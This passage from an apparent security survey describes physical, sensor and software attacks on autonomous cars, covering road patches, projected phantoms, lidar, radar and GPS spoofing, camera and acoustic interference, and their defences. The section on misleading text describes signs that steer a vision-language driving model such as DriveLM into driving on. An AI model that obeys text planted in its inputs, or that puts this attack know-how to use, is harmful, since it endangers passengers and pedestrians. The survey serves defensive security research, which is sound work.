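The 97% from the road tests is a narrower result than it appears, because an observer in the back seat watched the car's display and the experiment did not measure whether the car would brake. Two researchers worked on both this study and the one by Wang and colleagues, so replication by another group would be valuable. The two results are still consistent, since memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign but hinders one who wants it to miss a sign.

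### Patches on the road and errors in the map

Lane keeping can be attacked through the road surface, because the car steers continuously by what its camera sees there. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2021) designed a patch that looks like dirt or worn asphalt and makes the lane detector output a lane that bends to one side. The car's position in each frame depends on how it steered in the previous one, so the team had to simulate the car's motion while computing the pattern.

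In tests on a production lane-centring system, the patch pushed the car out of its lane in more than 97.5% of 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, after less than 0.903 seconds on average. That is shorter than a typical driver's reaction time, which matters at level 2, where an attentive driver is the main safeguard. The success rate depends on the attacker knowing the model and getting a large patch onto a road without anyone removing it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) warns against reading too much into success rates measured on single components. It cites attacks that hid objects from a detector more than 70% of the time but did not affect the car once tracking and planning were running.

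A newer target is the map that a car builds as it drives. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving*, studied models that turn camera images into road boundaries and lane dividers, which spares companies the cost of surveying every street. These models tend to predict roads whose two sides mirror each other, so where one side branches off, as at a fork, they often draw a straight road. With no attacker involved, one model drew 60 of 100 such scenes as symmetrical, and another got about a third wrong.

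An attacker can encourage this mistake with a patch at the roadside, or with a flashlight that dazzles the camera (a sensor attack in this report's terms). Well-placed interference can hide a turning from the map or make it appear earlier than it is. In tests on recorded drives, 44% of the targeted scenes ended with a route the car could no longer reach. Planned paths also hit a real road boundary more often, but the reported figure of up to 27% is the increase in the abstract and the resulting rate in the introduction. Both kinds of interference worked on a test vehicle at five real locations.

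A roadside position is an advantage for the attacker because, as Lou and colleagues point out, objects on the carriageway are easy to spot and may break traffic law. Some companies combine their cars' maps into one shared map, so an error could persist after the attack and spread to vehicles that never passed the patch.

### Projections, shapes and placed objects

An attacker can alter a scene with light and leave no physical trace. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla on Autopilot braked for it. They also inserted a road sign into a digital billboard advertisement for a fraction of a second, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. A person is unlikely to notice so brief an image, but a camera that takes many frames a second can record it. In both cases, the fault is that the software treats a flat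 picture as a real object.

Other attacks need no projector. Gupta and Passerone describe a team that used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which the classifier then identified as 80 km/h. Others used shadows, or patches that look harmless by day but reflect a car's headlights at night. These attacks are cheap, but the sun must be in the right place or the night dark enough. Lou and colleagues consider this dependence on lighting a serious practical limit for phantom lanes and shadows too.

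A lidar measures distance and shape and largely ignores printed patterns, so an attacker can fool it by changing an object's geometry. In *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) computed a shape that, when placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the whole vehicle from the lidar detector with a success rate of 80%. The optimisation resembles the one for patches, but it moves the corners of a three-dimensional mesh instead of changing colours. Gupta and Passerone also report the opposite effect, with 3D-printed polyhedra that detectors mistook for vehicles. Other researchers have designed objects that both camera and lidar miss.

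Specially designed objects placed in a scene can make detectors miss or misjudge a vehicle without touching it. The SABER attack, which Gupta and Passerone also describe, does this to detectors that convert several camera images into a view from above. The result suggests that these detectors rely heavily on what usually surrounds a vehicle. Another attack, AdvRoad, uses posters that blend into the road surface to make camera-based detectors report an obstacle where the poster lies.

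### Manoeuvres against prediction and boxes against planning

An attacker can drive in a way that makes the victim's prediction software forecast wrongly, without interfering with its perception. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, searched for slight changes to a vehicle's past path that would do this while keeping its motion physically possible. Across three prediction models and three datasets, the changes increased the forecasting error by more than 150%. Some of the wrong forecasts would make the victim brake hard.

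In their 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues argue that an error reaches the prediction module only if it appears reliably in every frame and changes over time. They judge that existing lidar spoofing techniques can meet both conditions. A real car meets them without special equipment, but the attacker has to drive the computed path accurately enough in real traffic. The experiments are stronger evidence that the forecasts are fragile than that a human driver could exploit them on demand.

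A planner's caution can also be a weakness. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, tested whether ordinary objects beside the road could make a driverless car give up a manoeuvre that it could safely complete. They wrote rules for when a planner should carry on, for example when the only obstacles are cardboard boxes lying off the road. Their tool, PlanFuzz, then searched for arrangements of objects that made a planner break a rule. It found nine previously unknown weaknesses in three planners from open-source driving systems.

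In these cases, the boxes are real and the car detects them correctly, but the planner still stops or refuses to proceed. A better detector would not help, and loosening the planner's safety margins could make the car drive less cautiously near a child standing at the kerb. The attack usually blocks a lane rather than causing a crash, so it is less dangerous, but it is also easy to pass off as an accident because anyone might leave a box at the roadside.

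### Patches against end-to-end driving models

Recent work has moved from attacking detectors to attacking models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests patches on such planners with NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded drives. Across the test drives, patches raised the share of paths with an unsafe time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8% for one planner, DiffusionDrive. On a single example drive, its collision rate rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. The patches never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way, so the main danger was hitting something in front. NAVSIM does not let the car drive on, so the results don't show whether the planner would have recovered a moment later.

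Sun and colleagues designed JackZebra to lead a car to another destination while it drives normally and obeys traffic rules, so that a passenger in an unfamiliar city might not notice. The attacker's vehicle stays in front of the victim and displays patches on a screen mounted on its back. A program computes these patches before the attack, each intended to produce a certain response such as a left turn. During the drive, a camera on the attacker's vehicle tracks how the victim reacts, and the system switches to a stronger patch if the victim turns too little.

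In simulation, JackZebra brought the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack was tested against two driving models with different designs and also on a small model car. The test conditions favour the attacker because the victim relies mainly on its cameras, the attacker stays directly in front of it and, in the "graybox" setting, the attacker has the model's weights or a similar model. A harder setting, in which the attacker must rely on patches that transfer from another model, is closer to what an outsider would face. A robotaxi that compares its position with its booked route would also detect the diversion fairly soon, but this helps only if the software or a remote operator responds.

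### Misleading text in the scene

Some driving systems use vision-language models that can read, so an attacker can use written words instead of the computed patterns that earlier attacks required. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text in the image lowered accuracy by 26% on average. Text added digitally had about the same effect as real handwriting.

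Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, used signs to attack machines that act on what they read. One target was DriveLM, a research driving system that answers a chain of questions about the scene before it chooses an action. In one scene pedestrians are crossing, so the right decision is to stop. DriveLM still chose to stop when a person held a sign reading "Go Onward" or "Proceed". When the team changed the colours of the "Proceed" sign, DriveLM drove on.

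CHAI searches over both the wording and the look of the sign, including its font, size, colour and position. It also looks for one sign that works across many images of a scene, because the attacker can't know exactly which image the car will capture. Expectation over transformation averages over views for the same reason. The attacker must be able to query the model and know the instructions its developers gave it, but doesn't need access to its internals. CHAI succeeded in 81.8% of tests on DriveLM and at least 87% on a real robotic vehicle. It worked in English, Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English.

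These figures do not transfer directly to a commercial robotaxi. DriveLM's decisions pass through text, so a sentence in the scene can influence them almost directly. In Waymo's cars, the language model is only one input to the planned path, and the separate trajectory check should reject a path that runs through pedestrians. The check would be less likely to reject a path if a sign sent the car down a wrong but safe street.

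Models also differ in how easily text misleads them. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) varied text size and visual conditions and found that each model had its own pattern of weaknesses. They conclude that no single defence will suit all models. A company that replaces its language model may therefore have to retest its defences against misleading text.

### Defences and their limits

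The simplest defences clean up the image before it reaches the detector. Ma and colleagues tried compression, noise, two kinds of smoothing and a reduction in colour depth against DiffSign. At high strength, all except the colour reduction lowered the attack's success rate, but none stopped it. Programs that search for patches and mask them did no better overall. DiffSign posters still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time against three such programs. The strictest of the three also cut the detection of genuine signs to 4%, which would make the car useless at junctions, while the most lenient kept 97% of genuine detections but stopped hardly any attacks. Both results occur because the posters look like ordinary street art, which makes them hard for a patch finder to identify.

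In adversarial training, engineers train a model on attacked images with the correct answers, recomputing the attack as the model improves. The training minimises the loss under the worst change that an attacker could make, which is the mirror image of the calculation in JackZebra. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues trained an image classifier this way on small photographs of animals and vehicles. It classified about 87% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95% after ordinary training. Under a strong attack it classified about 46% correctly, whereas an undefended model gets almost none right. The training covered only faint changes spread over the whole image, so it gives no particular protection against a bright sticker or a ghost on a poster. Lou and colleagues used a simpler, related method for map drawing. They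 trained the models further on asymmetrical roads, which improved the models and weakened the attack because it addressed the bias that the attack exploited.

**Certified patch robustness** means proving, rather than testing, that a classifier resists patches up to a given size. PatchCleanser, by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), covers parts of the image with a set of masks chosen so that at least one hides any patch up to that size. If the classifier gives the same answer under every pair of masks, no patch of that size anywhere in the image can change the final result. On a standard set of photographs, the method classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and guaranteed a correct result for 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

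PatchCleanser's guarantee is narrow. It assumes a small patch on a real object, but stickers on a STOP sign can cover much of its face when the sign fills the frame. PatchCleanser also classifies whole images, while a car has to find many objects in each one. An appearing attack puts up a poster where there was no sign, so the masks have no correct label to recover. Running the classifier many times per image may also take more time than a moving car has.

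**Checks against scene context** test whether a detected object makes sense where it is. Nassi and colleagues built a check for phantoms from four small networks that assess an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings. It recognised 99.4% of real objects and accepted no phantoms in their tests. Such a check suits projections, which are flat and glow oddly, better than printed posters, which have a real surface in normal light. Ma and colleagues tested a related method that compares an image's meaning with the classifier's output. It caught DiffSign posters without text but missed those with text, even when people could not read the text as a sign. For language models, a context check would have to separate words that regulate traffic, which are often handwritten on temporary signs at roadworks, from other words beside the road.

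**Sign positions stored in the map** are the most direct defense against hiding attacks, because the car can stop at a mapped STOP sign whatever its camera reports. This works only on mapped roads and only while the map is current. It helps much less against appearing attacks, which are also the ones that work best on production cars. The car can't safely ignore every unmapped STOP sign, because a road crew may have put one up that morning, but if it obeys them all, it will also stop for fakes. Cars that build their own maps gain the least, because the stored positions come from the same cameras that the attacker is trying to fool.

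## Attacks on the sensors themselves

Sensor attacks work because most sensors accept any signal of the right form, regardless of its source. A stored map helps a car that misses a STOP sign, but it can't show whether a wall across the lane in the lidar data is real.

### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar fires a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

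d = c·Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between the pulse and its echo. If an echo arrives 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) after the pulse, the lidar reports an object 15 metres away. It repeats the measurement in thousands of directions to build a point cloud.

An attacker can fire a laser of the same wavelength at the lidar. If the false pulse arrives when the lidar expects an echo and is stronger than the real one, the lidar calculates the distance from the false pulse's arrival time. The lidar assigns each point to the direction of its own pulse, so changing the arrival time only moves the false point nearer or further along that line.

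### Ghost objects

In 2015 Petit and colleagues received a lidar's pulses and sent them back, which added at least 200 false points to its data. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues point out in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023) that a false object made this way can't appear nearer than the attacker's device or in a different direction from it. The device itself would then be a nearer obstacle than the false object.

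Later attackers predicted the pulses instead. According to *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022), many lidars rotate at a constant speed and fire in a fixed order, which manufacturers often publish. An attacker who detects one pulse can work out when the lidar will fire in any other direction and time a false echo for each. Researchers call this synchronization, and it can make a ghost appear closer to the lidar than the attacker is.

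Early devices could not inject enough points to copy a car. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), Cao, Xiao and colleagues could inject only about 60 points into a Velodyne VLP-16, a popular rotating lidar, whereas a real car just ahead returns about 2,000. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, reported no obstacle until they computed a pattern of points that exploited its detector. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues used about 200 points to place a ghost vehicle five to eight metres ahead. Such small patterns can work because a detector must also recognise real cars that are far away or mostly hidden, which return few points.

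Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues improved the optics and electronics and injected more than 6,000 points into a VLP-16 from two to ten metres away. The points landed within about 10 centimetres of their intended positions, although the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. An attacker could now simulate a complete car without exploiting a weakness in the detector. This undermined several software defences that look for fake objects with too few points or an unnatural shape.

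Of the seven lidars on which the team measured false points, only the VLP-16 allowed an attacker to choose the ghost's shape, so it is a poor guide to other lidars. The Velodyne VLP-32c fires two lasers at once, so false points always appear in pairs at the same distance. The five newer units either randomize the timing of their pulses or mark them with a fingerprint, a pattern that the lidar looks for in the echo. Makers added these features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but they also prevent an attacker from synchronizing with the lidar.

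### Making objects disappear

Lidars discard echoes from very short distances, where measurements are unreliable. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues exploited this filter by timing false echoes so that real points seemed to lie inside the discarded zone. The lidar then deleted those points, including ones on a pedestrian. The attack must be synchronized with the lidar, so it fails on newer models.

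Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues developed a high-frequency removal attack that does not require predicting the lidar's timing. The attacker fires pulses much faster than the lidar does, so a false pulse arrives during almost every measurement and scatters the points on a real object to random distances. In an outdoor test, the attack hid five parked vehicles for more than ten seconds from a detector used in Apollo.

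The team also simulated a car approaching a stationary one at 40 km/h, with Apollo steering and braking. When the attack began at least 18 metres before the obstacle, the car hit it in all ten runs with the VLP-16 and all ten with the Robosense Helios, a lidar that varies its timing. An attack that began at ten metres was too late to cause a collision in either case. With the Hesai XT32, which uses fingerprints, the car did not collide at any attack distance.

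Lidar attacks can also target localization. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) presents an attack that analyses where matching the point cloud to the map is most vulnerable. Another attack, included in a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, uses false points to slow the detector.

### Attacks at road speed

Most earlier experiments used stationary lidars, and none used one moving faster than 5 km/h. At a distance, the main difficulty is aiming, because a one-degree error misses by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside device that tracks the lidar by its infrared light. A lidar must emit light to work, so an infrared camera can find it even when it is too small to recognise in an ordinary picture.

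The team drove a car with a lidar on its roof at up to 60 km/h past a pedestrian beside a private road, and began the attack from about 110 metres away. They used high-frequency removal against the Livox Horizon, which varies its pulse timing. They needed a new version of the attack for the Hesai AT128, which uses fingerprints. In an earlier form of fingerprinting, the lidar sends pairs of pulses with a changing gap between them, and accepts a false pair if its gap is close enough. Firing pulses faster makes a match more likely but overheats the attacker's laser and weakens it. The new version therefore fires very fast bursts only while the lidar is scanning the object the attacker wants to hide.

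The table shows how often the detectors missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, assuming that a successful attack means a missed pedestrian. The columns without an attack come from the team's own baseline runs.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attacked | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attacked | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
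| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon result is strong. Without the attack, the detector almost always found the pedestrian between 10 and 50 metres. Under attack, it almost never did until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed. The AT128 result is weaker than its headline figure of 100% suggests. The attack clearly worked beyond 50 metres, but between 20 and 30 metres the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without it. The team attributes the drop at short range to the attacker's device missing some of the lidar's pulses, since the attacker loses a scan with each missed pulse.

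They also attacked a small self-driving vehicle that ran Autoware, another open-source driving system. Under a removal attack at 5 km/h, the vehicle drove into an inflatable car that it had stopped for when it was not under attack. When they injected a ghost wall while the vehicle was moving at 15 km/h, it stopped and stayed stopped throughout the attack. These tests show that a lidar attack can control a whole vehicle, but they used a VLP-32c lidar from 2017 and a simple detector that groups neighbouring points. The test site also limited them to low speeds.

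Nobody has published such a test on a commercial robotaxi. Waymo makes its own lidars and doesn't sell them, so neither Sato study covers them, and the earlier one also left out 1550-nanometre lidars. The attacker's equipment is less of an obstacle. The device cost about $2,300 in parts, and the laboratory instruments that ran it cost about $11,000 more. Most of that $11,000 went on one instrument that the team says cheaper electronics could replace. Fog, heavy rain and snow weaken the attack, but they also weaken the lidar.

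### Radio interference with a lidar

An attacker can also interfere with a lidar without using laser light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) aimed electromagnetic waves at five commercial lidars. The waves induce unwanted currents in a lidar's electronics, and the effect depends on which circuit picks them up. Interference in the receiving circuit can look like an echo. The circuits that steer the beam and the sensors that monitor the lidar's condition are also vulnerable. The team disturbed, added and removed points, and switched a lidar off.

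Electronic products have to pass electromagnetic compatibility tests, which check that ordinary interference doesn't disrupt them. Jin and colleagues found that strict testing did not prevent the attack, since the tests don't cover a signal tuned to one circuit. Metal shielding and cable filters reduce the interference, but radio waves can still enter through the window a lidar needs for its light, unless that window has a conductive coating. Distance also limits the attack, because the field weakens quickly as it spreads.

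### Defences for lidar

Random pulse timing is the cheapest defence, and it works best against ghosts. The attacker can't predict when the next pulse will leave, so false points meant to form a car scatter along the beam. The scatter is only about 1.5 metres on the Helios but about 33 metres on the Ouster OS1-32. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues applied the measured scatter to recorded driving data and tested five detectors. Random timing reduced the average success rate of a ghost car from between 80% and 100% to between 16% and 34%.

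The detector's training data affects how much the defence helps. One detector design accepted 16% of the scattered ghosts when trained on data from Waymo, but all of them when trained on nuScenes, another public dataset. The nuScenes version would report a car from as few as ten points, so it was very easy to fool with ghosts but harder than the Waymo version to fool with missing points. Tuning a detector to reject ghosts may therefore make removal attacks easier.

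Fingerprints protect better against attacks that remove a car than against attacks that add a ghost car. An XT32 under attack loses only about a hundred scattered points, so the car's outline remains. But a hundred points can be enough to create a ghost car, and in tests on recorded data, a fingerprint of this strength lowered the success rate of ghost cars by only about 3 percentage points.

A more complex fingerprint would need more pulses, and eye safety limits the total laser power. If a lidar splits the power for one measurement among N pulses, its range falls to roughly 1/√N of what it would be with one pulse. A lidar that detects a car at 200 metres with one pulse would detect it at only about 100 metres with four. Lidars at 1550 nanometres can emit more power because the eye tolerates that wavelength much better.

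*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) presents a lidar chip that fingerprints each laser pulse with new random parameters. The design assumes that an attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict these parameters, which is safer than relying on a secret pattern. But the fingerprint only helps if the receiver can detect the real echo amid the attacker's light.

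Another approach is to recover the scene after an attack. Once a lidar has reduced the light it received to a list of points, nearly all the points in the attacked area are random noise, and software can't restore the original shape from them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) therefore starts from the full record of received light over time, which may still contain the real echo alongside the false ones.

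Detecting a removal attack should be much easier than undoing it, because the scattered points look like random noise and rarely occur otherwise. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest that the car slow down when it detects an attack, as human drivers do when they can't see well, but they regard responding safely in every situation as an open problem. An attacker who can't cause a crash could still trigger the detector to hold up traffic. Fitting several lidars would help only partly, because makers usually avoid overlapping scans and an attacker could use more than one device.

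### Radar

A car's radar transmits chirps, radio waves whose frequency rises steadily, and compares each echo with the chirp it is still sending. The echo left earlier, so its frequency is lower. Khan and colleagues describe how the radar multiplies the two signals to obtain a "beat signal", whose frequency gives the distance:

f = 2·R·S / c

Here f is the beat frequency, R is the distance to the object, S is the slope of the chirp (how fast its frequency rises) and c is the speed of light. If the object is 50 metres away, the signal takes a third of a microsecond to reach it and return. With a slope of 30 MHz per microsecond, the chirp rises by 10 MHz in that time, so the beat frequency is 10 MHz. The radar measures speed from small changes in the echo's phase from one chirp to the next.

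The formula also shows that an attacker has to estimate the chirp's slope and timing accurately. If the false chirp's slope is 1% wrong, the beat frequency drifts by 12 MHz over a 40-microsecond chirp. The signal's energy then spreads over a wide range of distances, and the radar registers extra noise instead of an object. A timing error of 100 nanoseconds moves the ghost by 15 metres, just as with lidar. Even a clock that is off by one part in a million accumulates an error of 50 nanoseconds, or 7.5 metres, in a twentieth of a second.

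Getting the speed right is harder still. A car approaching at 10 metres per second moves half a millimetre between chirps 50 microseconds apart, which shifts the phase of a 77 GHz signal by about a quarter of a cycle. A spoofer has to reproduce this shift in every chirp, or the ghost's speed won't match its changing position.

Attackers don't always need to know the radar's specifications. According to Zhang and colleagues, some spoofers watch the radar's transmissions and estimate the slope, period and length of a frame (a group of chirps) to predict the next frame. Researchers have used this method to make radars detect false objects, miss real ones and report others in the wrong position. Changing an object's apparent direction is harder because the attacker must precisely control the angle from which the signal seems to arrive. Passive tags made of engineered material can create false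 objects or hide real ones without a transmitter.

A radar spoofer has one physical advantage, which is that its signal travels only one way. Its strength falls with the square of distance, while a real echo's falls with the fourth power because the radar's signal weakens on the way to the object and again on the way back. A fairly weak transmitter can therefore compete with a real echo, although hiding an object takes more power because the attacker has to saturate the receiver. In 2016 Yan, Xu and Liu jammed the radar on a stationary Tesla Model S, and the vehicle in front of it vanished from the car's display. A stationary car is the easiest target, and they used expensive laboratory equipment to generate the signal.

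Zhang and colleagues trace radar spoofing through to braking or a collision only for cars that rely on radar alone. For the passive tags, they require only that radar dominates sensor fusion and that the road situation suits the attack. Both attacks therefore matter less for a robotaxi with several kinds of sensor than for an ordinary car whose emergency braking or blind-spot warning depends on radar.

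The radar can resist spoofing by changing its chirps unpredictably. If the slope and start time differ from frame to frame, a spoofer has to estimate them again each time. Engineers have less freedom to vary the chirps within a frame, because the usual method of measuring speed needs chirps of the same form at regular intervals. Varying the chirps also doesn't protect against a jammer that covers the whole band with noise.

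### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. The measured distance to satellite i is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's unknown position, sᵢ is the satellite's known position and b is the error of the receiver's clock. Position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. An attacker who transmits counterfeit signals with suitable delays can make the equations give a different position. A delay of ten nanoseconds changes a measured distance by three metres.

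GPS signals are vulnerable to spoofing partly because they come from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away and arrive weaker than the receiver's own background noise, so a small transmitter nearby can overpower them. They can also be imitated. The receiver finds the signals by searching for a code that identifies each satellite, and the codes of the standard civilian GPS signal are public and carry no proof of origin.

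In a crude attack, the attacker can jam the receiver until it loses the satellites, then transmit counterfeit signals when it searches again. The interruption and the sudden jump in position reveal the attack. In a gradual takeover, the attacker first transmits copies that line up with the real signals, so the position doesn't change. The attacker then raises the power until the receiver follows the copies, and slowly alters their delays so that the reported position drifts away from the true one without a jump.

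To take over a GPS receiver smoothly, an attacker's counterfeit signals must line up closely with the real ones. One element of the GPS code lasts about a microsecond, which corresponds to 300 metres, and the takeover will not be smooth if the signals are misaligned by much more than that. The attacker therefore has to track the car's approximate position, which in practice means driving nearby or watching from the roadside. Software that compares the GPS position with data from the car's wheels and motion sensors also limits how fast the attacker can shift the false position. Whether the false position affects the steering depends on how the car combines it with other data.

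In 2018 Zeng, Liu and colleagues designed false routes that roughly matched the shape of the real roads, so that each turn instruction still made sense to the driver. In their driving simulator, 95% of participants followed the navigation to the wrong place. In 2019 Regulus Cyber, an Israeli company, reported that false signals made a Tesla Model 3 with Navigate on Autopilot slow down and leave the road well before its exit. The company sells protection against spoofing, so it had a commercial interest in the result. Navigate on Autopilot is also a level 2 system, so the driver could have intervened.

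Europe's Galileo system introduced a service in 2025 that adds cryptographic proof of origin to the data its satellites broadcast. Each satellite sends a code computed with a secret key and releases the key only after it is too late for a forger to use it. This protects the content of the message but not its arrival time, so an attacker can still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and they will pass the cryptographic check. Receivers with several antennas can catch many such attacks, because real signals come from all over the sky and an attacker's usually come from a single transmitter. Neither method keeps a receiver working when someone jams it.

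### Cameras

Camera sensors made of silicon respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see, and the filters that most cameras have against it may let some through. Zhang and colleagues list infrared attacks that cause false detections, misread traffic lights and errors in the car's estimate of its position. Strong visible light can also mislead software that estimates depth by comparing images from two cameras. If the light produces flares in different places in the two images, the software may calculate an obstacle where there is none.

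Most digital cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of an image one after another. A laser that flickers at the right rate lights up only some rows and leaves a coloured stripe across the picture. In *Rolling Colors*, a 2022 study, Yan, Xu and colleagues placed this stripe over the traffic light in the image and tested the attack on two traffic-light recognition systems and five cameras. The highest success rates were 86.25% for making the software mistake a green light for red and 30% for making it mistake a red light for green. The attack worked over consecutive frames on a moving vehicle more than 40 metres away.

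The less dangerous error is therefore easier to cause. A car that stops at a green light holds up traffic and risks a rear-end collision, while one that runs a red light may hit crossing traffic. Yan and colleagues proposed redesigning the rolling shutter. A global shutter, which exposes all rows together, would remove the stripe, but the sensor costs more and the laser could still dazzle the camera.

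A translucent film on a camera lens needs no aiming. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2021) reported that such a film hid 42.27% of STOP signs from a detector, while the detector still found nearly 80% of other objects. This selectivity matters because a car could easily detect a lens that had gone dark. The film must be placed correctly, though, and cleaning the lens ends the attack. A fleet that inspects and washes its cars every day is more likely to catch it than a private owner.

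For the other camera attacks, the attacker has to keep a narrow beam on a lens a few millimetres wide while the car moves, and daylight weakens the beam's effect. Zhang and colleagues note that the results depend on the lighting. A better infrared filter helps against invisible light, but it also dims the image from cameras that rely on infrared at night.

### Inertial sensors and image stabilisers

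The inertial sensors in cars and phones contain a tiny weight on springs. When the car accelerates, the weight lags behind, and the sensor measures how far it has moved. Sound at the natural frequency of the springs makes the weight vibrate even when the car is not accelerating.

A vibration would average out to zero, but the sensor measures the weight's position only at intervals. If it takes 1,000 readings a second and the sound is at exactly 5,000 Hz, the weight completes five full vibrations between readings, so it is at the same point in its swing at every reading. The output then looks like a steady acceleration. By changing the frequency slightly, an attacker can make the false acceleration rise and fall.

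In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Sound could disturb the readings of 75% of them and control the output of 65%. They tested individual chips and small devices, whereas a chip in a moving car is surrounded by bodywork and road noise. Drones are more exposed because they use motion data hundreds of times a second to stay level. Zhang and colleagues expect such an attack to cause a collision in a car only if inertial data dominates sensor fusion and the road situation is unfavourable.

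Sound can blur a stabilised camera's image by making the stabiliser correct for movement that never happened. Ji, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Poltergeist* in 2021, using a Samsung S20 phone in a moving vehicle. Objects disappeared from the detector's output in 98.3% of attempts. Attempts to make the detector report a false object or the wrong class succeeded about 43% of the time, because blur removes detail more easily than it adds it. The result applies more directly to phones than to cars, because car cameras usually sit in a fixed mount and many have no stabiliser.

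Foam around the sensor absorbs some of the sound, but it takes up space and traps heat. Trippel and colleagues also proposed taking readings at slightly random intervals, so the vibration no longer adds up to a steady value. This software change is cheaper than replacing the sensor, but it works only where the software controls when the chip takes its readings. A sensor with a better built-in filter doesn't need either remedy.

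### Sensor interference outside research

The lidar, radar, camera and sound attacks described above all come from experiments, and there seems to be no well-documented case of anyone using one against a car on a public road. Surveys are a weak guide to whether this has happened, because Zhang and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both drew their material from research papers. An attack might also go unnoticed. A removal attack leaves speckle in the sensor logs, but a single hard brake for a ghost object resembles the false alarms that driver-assistance systems already produce.

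Interference with satellite signals, by contrast, is common and has affected road vehicles. In 2013 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed a fine of $31,875 for a driver who had used a GPS jammer in his company's truck, apparently to hide his movements from his employer. The jammer disrupted a satellite-based landing system at Newark airport. Many sellers present jammers as devices for jamming the user's own vehicle, as this driver was doing, but a jammer also affects any car near enough to receive its signal.

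Spoofing has affected drivers too. In 2016 journalists reported that phones near the Kremlin showed their location as Vnukovo airport, some 30 kilometres away, and that taxi passengers received bills based on the false location. The usual explanation is that the authorities wanted to keep drones away from the building, as many drones are programmed not to fly near airports. At the Geneva Motor Show in 2019, cars from several makers displayed a position in Buckingham, England, and the year 2036. A stray signal from test equipment could explain this at least as well as an attack.

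In each of these cases, the cars were not the intended targets, and the interference affected navigation displays, not automated steering. These cases still matter for driverless fleets because a permanent source of false signals in a city exposes every car in range at once, without anyone having to follow them. Such signals usually cause a large, sudden error, which a receiver can recognise far more easily than a gradual takeover.

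## Attacks on the car's computers and software

An attacker who controls software on the car can change a sensor's data after the sensor has measured it correctly. They don't have to deceive the sensor, so weather, distance and aim don't limit the attack. They do need access to the car's computers, which most published studies assume the attacker already has.

### What access the studies assume

The 2022 survey by Shen and colleagues covers six cyber-layer attacks from four papers. The papers differ in how much access to the car's systems the attacker starts with.

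Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues (2020), in *AVGuardian*, assume that the attacker has taken over one module of the driving software. They consider device drivers, the programs that operate hardware such as sensors, a likely entry point. Apollo's public change log lists fixes for bugs in the drivers for lidar, radar, satellite positioning and the CAN bus. Earlier researchers had used similar bugs to take over components of ordinary cars.

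In *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker has the driving system's source code and can alter its live camera feed. They deliberately avoid defining a full threat model and instead examine what someone with this access could do. They argue that such access is possible by pointing to open-source code, the possibility of a rogue employee, and a demonstration in which the security company Argus altered the video from an automotive camera.

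The attack in *Stealthy Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles with Cache Side Channels* (Luo, Myers and Suh, 2020) requires much less access. The attacker only needs to run an ordinary program, without special permissions, on the same processor as the localization software. Shen and colleagues label this "remote exploitation", but the program could also be an app that the owner installs.

In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) assume that the attacker can alter a trained model and get the altered version into use.

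| Study | Access assumed | What the attacker gains | Where the team tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Control of one driving module | Moves or deletes obstacles, reads the car's identification number | Apollo's simulator, with recorded sensor data |
| Jha and colleagues | Source code and the live camera feed | Makes the car brake hard or come dangerously close to others | Apollo in a driving simulator |
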